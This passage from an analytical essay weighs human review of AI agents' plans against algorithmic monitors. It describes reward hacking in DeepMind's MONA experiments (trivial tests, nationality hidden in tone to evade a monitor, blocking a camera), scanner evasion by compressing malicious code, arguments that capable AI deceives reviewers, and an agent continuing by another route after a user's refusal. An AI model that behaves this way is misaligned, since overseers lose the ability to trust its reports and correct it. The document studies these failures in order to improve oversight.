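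Kahneman and Klein give the defenders a good answer to the meta-analyses comparing rules with experts. Most of those studies concerned outcomes that are hard to predict from any available information, such as job turnover or suicide attempts. Formulas do better in these cases because they find weak cues and use them consistently. The studies don't show experts missing strong, obvious cues that a formula uses, and Kahneman and Klein think that people with enough practice and good feedback would usually find such cues. Formulas also do better when the right answer is almost always clear, because people's attention lapses. Experts therefore have their best chance against a formula when a plan contains strong cues but isn't routine.

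### What happens when people can overrule an algorithm

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, in which the median worker stayed 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red according to how well similar workers had done. Hiring managers saw the rating but could ignore it. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

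The researchers then looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test arrived. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Each increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate (about ten percentage points) went with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If exceptions reflected private knowledge, managers who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

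Some passed-over applicants were hired by the same firms in later months, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. In the firms that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

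The data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. The results held up when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. The study is also limited because these managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. They had little chance to discover their mistakes, much like someone who approves plans and moves on.

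*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, is more useful because it compares individual decision-makers. In a large mid-Atlantic US city, judges receive risk scores and a recommendation for each defendant but make the final decision. By law, they must consider only whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

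A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct whether or not she is a good forecaster. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, but cases reached judges more or less at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges released could stand in for similar ones whom strict judges detained. If the researchers had instead only assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in detention, their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm would have ranged from 0% to 98%.

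Using the random assignment, they estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when overruling it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random choices. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

Those judges were not obviously more experienced, and their politics and demographics were similar to the others'. They overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues think these judges made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The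 weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The evidence on why the judges differed is only suggestive, but it fits the idea of a high threshold for exceptions, because the better judges had relevant facts and did not let an unrelated case change their standards.

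Defenders of judgement can take this as proof that some people improve on an algorithm by overruling it, but it doesn't help much with choosing those people in advance. Grove and Meehl ask what, other than pride, would justify a clinician without a track record in assuming she is one of the few who beat the formula. One in ten is better odds than they had in mind, but a reviewer still needs evidence that she belongs to that tenth, however sure she feels.

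Putting reviewers under more pressure may not help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Advice can also change decisions without making anyone better informed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because they reduced the blame a judge would face if a lenient decision went wrong. If reviewers of plans behave similarly, some will follow a rule because it protects them from blame, even when they have noticed a fact that makes the rule wrong for that case.

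The wider evidence on combining people with AI is also discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when they were not. Losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, as approving or blocking a plan does.

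### What the averages leave out

Recht accepts Meehl's result but thinks people apply it too widely. One limit is that Meehl's question required a short list of possible answers. A reviewer looking at the Friday deletion can do more than approve or block it. She could ask the agent to back up the branch first, or she could message the colleague. A formula can rank such options if someone lists them beforehand, but it doesn't generate them. I think this is the defenders' strongest practical point, because a small change to a plan can often remove the risk that the reviewer would otherwise have to estimate.

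Formulas also need machine-readable data. This is much less of a limit than it was in 1954, and Recht notes that language models can now process detailed medical records. A monitor with access to the team's messages could find out about the lost laptop, but it would still miss anything that nobody wrote down.

Rules also become less accurate as the world changes. Recht says some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they stop working well within years. Kuncel and colleagues, however, found no evidence that changes in jobs had given expert judgement an advantage over formulas in hiring. They also cite Dawes's point that imprecise weights do little harm unless a factor counts in the wrong direction. This is reassuring about hiring, where the main parts of a manager's job have barely changed in decades, but AI agents change much faster. A long explanation attached to a command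 might be a sign of care in one model and of rationalisation in its successor. A rule fitted to the first model would then count long explanations in the wrong direction. Experienced reviewers could make the same mistake.

The last limit concerns people who care about a single case rather than the average. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, since his own life determines what he will do. Grove and Meehl reply by imagining two revolvers, one with five bullets in its six chambers and the other with one. A prisoner forced to play Russian roulette would choose the second gun, even though he will play only once. I think they are right about prediction. By the same reasoning, the colleague with the lost laptop should want whichever reviewer is less likely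 to let her work be deleted.

Recht's own objection is harder to answer. Officials such as judges and family doctors often consider benefits that the chosen measure of success leaves out, and a rule that removes their discretion also removes those benefits. For example, a deletion rule that counts repairs treats an hour's inconvenience the same as the loss of a year's research unless someone weights them differently.

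### Experts as sources of facts

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it into a decision. A 1943 study described by Grove and Meehl shows how little extra information can help when people have to combine it. College counsellors tried to predict students' grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. A formula that used only two of those facts predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

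As with the pathologists' biopsy ratings, expert impressions can be valuable when a formula combines them. In 1941, the psychologist Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Most of its 30 items required clinical judgement, including whether the patient had a Freudian "anal" or "oral" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 90% of the patients who recovered, and the psychiatric staff did so for 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The therapy staff also judged the outcomes, which Grove and Meehl think probably made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were.

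A company could draw useful facts out of plan reviewers with a premortem, a method that Kahneman and Klein recommend. A team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Before the Friday deletion, somebody might write that a colleague has just lost her laptop. A reviewer could then check for other copies and correct the score, which was based on the deletion being easy to undo. That would raise the total from 3 to 4, an estimated risk of 12%, and the rule would block the plan. But if the reviewer confirms that nobody has another copy, the loss is practically certain, and a sensible rule would block the deletion whatever the total.

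## The case for approving plans by foresight instead of rewarding results

Defenders of rules and of holistic judgement both want whichever reviewer predicts best. A third group of researchers worries more about what an agent learns from its scores. AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An agent that learns to suppress complaints about deleted branches, perhaps by muting the channel where people post them, improves its score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking or gaming.

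A reviewer who scored that step beforehand would probably see no point in muting the channel. Her forecasts may be less accurate than a record of what happened, but on this view they can still be a safer training signal, because nothing the agent does later can change her score.

### From approval-directed agents to process supervision

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess program would play the moves its overseer considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano accepted this weaker performance because he expected mistakes to do less damage than they would in an agent that pursues a goal. A careless overseer would make the agent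 careless, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error from its designers. He also hoped that people could make the overseer and the agent more capable together, with the overseer always slightly ahead.

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an AI research organisation, described a choice between supervising process and supervising outcomes. One of their examples is an AI that advises a business. Its developers could train it on the returns from its trades, product launches and hires, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it on decisions that look good in advance to a person using AI tools to evaluate them. People already trust some plans on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they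 had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

Stuhlmüller and Byun add that for some tasks, such as setting policy for the coming decades, outcome data is very hard or impossible to collect. They also expect strong pressure to reward results instead, because developers can almost always raise any single metric by training the whole system on it.

### How MONA changes what the agent maximises

The most developed version of the idea is a Google DeepMind training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The agent learns only from the score for its current step (myopic optimization), but that score includes a reviewer's estimate of how useful the step will be later (non-myopic approval).

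At step *i* of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of:

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step, the sum runs to the end of the task, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now can still score well if it raises later rewards, whether it does so as part of a good plan or by muting the complaints channel.

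MONA replaces the sum with:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

The new term, *A*ᵢ, is the reviewer's approval, which is her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The formula no longer includes later rewards, so the agent gains nothing at this step by making them easier to get.

Suppose an agent can start by either muting the channel or backing up the branches, and neither action earns an immediate reward. The numbers below are invented, the discount factor γ is 1, and the reviewer's approval counts in both kinds of training.

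| First step | Approval | Later rewards | Total in ordinary training | Total in MONA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mute the channel | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Back up the branches | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The reviewer gives muting 1 point because she thinks it is harmless but not much use. She doesn't have to realise it is a trick. Ordinary training still favours muting because the later rewards outweigh her score, while a MONA agent learns to back up the branches.

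Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing, which in turn affects the score that training maximises. In ordinary training this applies to every later state and reward, but in MONA it applies only to the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad step look good.

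A MONA agent can carry out long plans because the reviewer gives credit to steps that she expects to help later. In a post about the MONA paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah contrast this with the foresight an agent gets from ordinary training, which teaches it whatever led to a high total reward, whether or not anyone understands why. Earlier work on "process supervision" often scored each step but still passed the final reward back to earlier steps, so it kept the incentive that MONA removes.

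### Three tests of MONA

The researchers built three small environments in which gaming the reward takes more than one step. They used the same scores to train agents with each method, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In a coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but did better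 on the held-back tests. Both agents tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In another task, the agent rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and was rarely penalised, because the agent had learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances as manageable for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent scored about 70%, the best possible without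 using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

The last environment was a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that optimized for rewards far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, but a one-step MONA agent did not.

These experiments are better evidence for ignoring later rewards than for human foresight. No person judged the plans, and approval in the two language-model tasks amounted to a partial check on the tests and a penalty for mentioning nationality. The penalty seems to have mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it and rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. Both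 language-model tasks also had only two steps, far fewer than a working agent takes.

### What happens when approval is noisy or depends on results

On the grid, the researchers varied the quality of the approver's foresight by starting with perfect approval, calculated from the behaviour they wanted, and adding random noise. The noisier the approval, the less reliably the one-step agent did the task. Letting the agent count rewards a few steps ahead helped, and even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that gave good performance without gaming. Longer horizons brought the camera trick back. These results are encouraging, but the noise was random, so it didn't favour any particular kind of plan. An agent can learn to exploit a reviewer who consistently overrates confident explanations.

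Basing approval on simulated results worked badly. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish each application and used the score for its decision as approval. The agent still optimised one step at a time and could no longer coordinate with its own later self, but gaming returned because it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of deciding approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, a reviewer approves a step only if it would help her finish the task herself. She could instead predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, which is less restrictive and which they expect will often be the right choice. She could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might bet on a high reward without warning her. Simulations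 are riskier, especially if the agent completes the task in them. If she lets the agent finish the real task and bases her approval on the result, she is back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

This ranking is a problem for plan review, because a dry run is an obvious way to improve a forecast. A company can avoid the problem by using the dry run only to decide whether to block a plan and keeping the result out of the agent's training. Some feedback is probably harmless. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's designers, suggests in the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues that the approver of a computer-using agent should see the immediate effect of each action, which would prevent some simple mistakes.

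### A learned approver on the same grid

Nobody can calculate perfect approval for real work. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it on the grid with a learned approver made from two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it belonged to gaming. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

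| Training method | Gaming | Intended behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data the DeepMind team released. Heath ran the learned approver for only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the gap between 11.9% and 99.9% may have little to do with the approver. As Heath points out, the absence of gaming may not mean much either, because an agent that can't do the task has little chance to cheat at it. Most settings also had only one run.

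The classifiers learned from examples of gaming that somebody had already identified. A real approver might not have such examples, and MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when nobody can recognise the gaming. Heath's experiment shows that researchers can use a learned approver with MONA, but not whether a well-trained agent would then behave as intended.

### What approval by foresight costs

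An agent that learns only from foresight will miss good strategies whose value no reviewer can see in advance. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. In Go, missing these moves has no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the measure of success is unreliable, a plan that reviewers don't understand may score highly because it is brilliant or because it exploits the measure, and they may have no way to tell which.

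The agent can still outperform its reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is an expert, and her approval of a step equals the result she could expect if she took over right after it. An agent that picks the step with the highest approval does at least as well as she would, because her own choice is among its options. This guarantee depends on her estimates being correct. If she misjudges her own prospects, she could pass her mistakes on to the agent.

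Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expects the loss of capability to be much greater. He imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. A reviewer would need to know a great deal about the design to tell whether this is an excellent question. She would also have to prefer it to thousands of similar questions that lead nowhere, because the agent has no stake in the project's success. Ordinary training could wait for the supplier's answer before rewarding the question. Byrnes doubts that an agent could do much of significance without such feedback.

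Approval can also fail within a single step. In the coding task, an agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which takes no planning across steps. The approver can ask the agent to explain its proposals, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step gaming more likely. Byrnes expects the explanations to grow more elaborate, then manipulative, and to include falsehoods where reviewers can't check. That risk is one reason to hide an agent's explanations from a monitor, as Anthropic does.

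MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't plan ahead to cheat. An agent might acquire long-term goals of its own during training and pursue them even though it gets no reward for doing so. Byrnes accepts that MONA removes one incentive for seeking power but thinks this problem is still unsolved.

Given these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the agents of early 2025, whose gaming people could usually detect and correct. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and nobody fully trusts the monitor. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it. For example, an agent that loses points whenever a scanner finds malicious code might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

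### How large a step should be

MONA does not stop an agent from gaming its reward within a single step, so its designers advise making each step as large as reviewers can judge accurately. A step should also be well below the size at which it could do unacceptable damage on its own. The designers admit that nobody knows how small a step must be to meet that limit when agents are very capable.

Steps can also be too small. Shah suggests treating about 100 clicks as one step instead of having someone approve each click. He also expects reviewers to recover from many mistakes. If an agent is booking a restaurant table and the reviewer carelessly lets it open the menu, she can see the error in the history and approve going back. This works for errors the agent can undo, but deletions often can't be undone.

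In the plan to clean up old branches, the agent could list the branches and mark the old ones in one step. This changes nothing that matters and gives the reviewer a list of names to check. Deleting branches from the shared server should be a separate step, perhaps in batches small enough for her to look up every name.

Reviewing small steps doesn't solve the problem if the agent still learns from final results. In the coding task, each trivial test was correct and worth approving, and the tests became a trick only when combined with the code that followed. A company that adds step-by-step review to an agent with ordinary training may catch bad actions, but the agent still has an incentive to spread a trick over several harmless-looking steps.

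### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that people can judge the plans of an AI more capable than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2022. He argues that a more capable planner considers options its reviewer would never think of, so the reviewer can't compare its choice with all the alternatives or foresee everything the choice leads to.

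Reviewers also only partly understand the world in which a plan takes effect. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physics they don't know. He concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plans beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

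Nate Soares, also of MIRI, adds that an ambitious plan branches instead of following a single sequence of events. An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and then decide what to make. Whoever approves this plan is mostly trusting the AI to make good decisions later, since the plan doesn't yet contain them.

The remaining premise is that an AI that maximises people's ratings will tend to find the plans they overrate, because people make systematic errors when they rate things. Yudkowsky also expects a sufficiently capable AI to deceive its reviewers deliberately.

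The harm from selection depends on the kind of error. Suppose that the true value of plans and the reviewer's errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and that the agent proposes the plan she would rate highest. On average, half of that plan's apparent advantage over the average plan is real. The best-looking of 1,000 plans would seem about 4.6 standard deviations of true value better than average and would really be about 2.3 better, so the reviewer would overrate it but still benefit from the search.

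Suppose that one plan in 1,000 misleads the overseer so badly that she prefers it to every honest plan. An agent that considers 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, but an agent that considers 10,000 will almost certainly find one and propose it. Searching harder then makes the outcome worse, and MONA doesn't prevent this, because the agent still maximises approval within each step. Smaller steps help only by limiting how much damage a misleading step can do.

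Yudkowsky's conclusion is about plans that could change the fate of the world and that people couldn't devise themselves. It applies less well to a present-day agent's plan to delete branches, because the reviewer can often look up the facts she lacks, such as who is using a branch. The argument becomes stronger as agents take on work that their reviewers don't understand.

### Is checking easier than devising?

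The usual reply to the sceptics is that people can judge many things they couldn't have produced. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Christiano argues that this holds for research and development in almost every field. Farquhar and colleagues rely on the principle when they let a reviewer approve plans she couldn't carry out herself.

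The reply works well when the reviewer can apply a clear test before anything happens. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Similarly, an agent might spend a long time working out which of several hundred branches are safe to delete because the main code already contains their work. A reviewer can confirm each answer with a single command.

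Checking is harder when a flaw is subtle. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before someone found the mistake. Kempe's mistake was honest, but an agent that learns from approval has an incentive to produce arguments whose flaws reviewers miss. Similarly, writing code that appears to work is usually much easier than proving that it always will.

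A reviewer can reject a plan after finding one serious fault, but to approve it safely she must be confident that there are none. If the plan is to delete branches from a server, she can quickly see whether a branch contains unmerged work, but she might have to ask everyone with access to find out whether anyone needs that work. She can make her job easier by insisting on a plan she can check, with every branch named and a tested backup in place. She then doesn't need to know whether anyone will miss a branch, because the team can restore it.

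## Do people catch bad plans and dangerous actions?

People usually approve a dangerous command when it appears in the middle of routine ones. Anthropic tested this before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

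The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

This decline looks like approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term for users who stop paying close attention after approving many prompts. Fatigue is probably the main cause, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50, so part of the decline could be due to differences between the testers who got that far and those who didn't.

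### What a person adds to a monitor

Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other counts were calculated by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the monitor or the tester objected to would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, raising detection from 89.0% with the monitor alone to 89.6%. To gain those 0.6 percentage points, people would have to read every command the monitor allows, and in ordinary work nearly all of those are harmless.

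A second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands the monitor blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. The commands the monitor allowed were presumably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

A reviewer who caught half of the 116 would raise detection to 94.5%. To catch them, the reviewer would probably need information the monitor lacks, such as that a colleague has lost a laptop. A company could also ask a person about only the few commands the monitor can't clearly classify, so that the person would rarely see 50 prompts in one session. Anthropic's study tested neither arrangement.

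### Weaknesses of the tester study

The testers were doing paid work in a disposable environment, so they had less reason to stop a command than a developer whose own project it would wipe. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and they had no release deadline.

The study doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it can't show how well they separated dangerous commands from harmless ones. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts overall. If the testers refused harmless prompts about that often, they were clearly noticing some of the danger early in a session, but after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

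Anthropic also sells the product, and the result supports a change the company wanted to make. If the planted commands were mostly of the kinds it had designed the monitor to block, the test favoured the monitor. Still, the gap of 800 to 6 is so large that a fairer test would more likely narrow it than reverse it. A bigger limitation for plan review is that the testers judged single commands, while a plan reviewer makes one decision about many steps and may give it more thought.

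### Why an approval rate doesn't measure accuracy

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts and the 39% rejection rate for plans don't measure whether Claude Code's users object to the right things. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and two reviewers each refuse 30, for a 97% approval rate. The first refuses all 10 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, while the second chooses at random and will usually catch none of the harmful ones.

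The same goes for plans, which users often reject for reasons unrelated to safety.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue, because they show people choosing not to review at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

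*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, describes people who click through familiar prompts and skip review when they are short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

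*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information, for instance because it named a script to run but didn't show what the script would do. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review prevents damage.

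### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in the flagged sessions it had graded for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The sessions were from May and June 2026, on accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

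These sessions involved real work, which the tester study did not, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Comparing the safety of the two modes therefore also requires the number of unflagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe.

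Auto mode was also still optional at the time, and the people who turned it on may have been more experienced or may have given their agents different work. Or they might have used it for longer tasks with more opportunities for damage, which would bias the comparison the other way. Manual approval doesn't guarantee that a person read each command. About half of users had rules that let some commands through without asking, so some of the harmful actions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt.

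### When people review whole plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the most detailed study of plan review, asked 248 people to work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. Three of its plans were correct and three had flaws the researchers knew about.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One could edit each plan before it ran, another could correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. The researchers counted a judgement as sound if the participant trusted a plan that the researchers had rated as fully correct, or distrusted one that the researchers hadn't.

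| Task | Researchers' view of the original plan | Sound judgements, by group | Correct results with no user involvement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

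Participants mostly trusted every plan, so they did well when the plan was good and badly when it was flawed. He et al. think the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible. Each had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for.

Letting people edit plans helped with one flaw but made other plans worse. The currency plan put two transactions into a single step, and the system dropped one because it could carry out only one action per step. Some participants split the step in two, which raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing lowered the quality of all three correct plans, and the success rate for the alarms fell from about 92% to about 79%. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so most weren't approving everything by reflex, but they often changed the wrong things.

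The last column of the table shows that the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, which means many of the people whose trust the researchers counted as misplaced would have been right about the outcome. The trip plan was correct but almost always failed, because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The study therefore measured whether people agreed with experts about a plan's quality, which is not quite the same as whether they could predict its outcome.

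Nobody could have found the wrong itinerary in the plan, because the agent hadn't chosen it yet. When participants could check each action during the run, the trip's success rate rose to about 22%. Checking during a task can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, either at the end of a task or at a few points during it. The intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study focused on when to check rather than whether people notice more errors.

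The participants in the study by He and colleagues were crowd workers, and the flaw in the currency plan broke a formatting rule they had learned only minutes earlier. Current agents write better plans, so there should be fewer flaws to find, but the remaining ones may be harder to see.

A more recent study suggests that planning can help even if reviewers don't become better at catching mistakes. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening when such an action did occur. One possible reason for the reduction is that agreeing on a plan makes the request clearer to the agent.

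### A reasonable process can hide a wrong result

Several studies have tested whether people can find mistakes in work that an agent has finished. This should be easier than judging a plan, because the reviewer can see what happened. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, a problem that wouldn't have been visible in a plan to "look up the ticket prices". Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the right answer.

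In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with its own set of questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent's process seemed reasonable. This is a bad sign for plan review, because a plan consists almost entirely of a proposed process.

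Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, participants were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

Programmers who supervise agents rely on similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers use test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume an agent will follow its plan.

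*Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), shows how badly the first of these shortcuts can fail. The researchers gave 36 people who could program in Python a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't reveal. They had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

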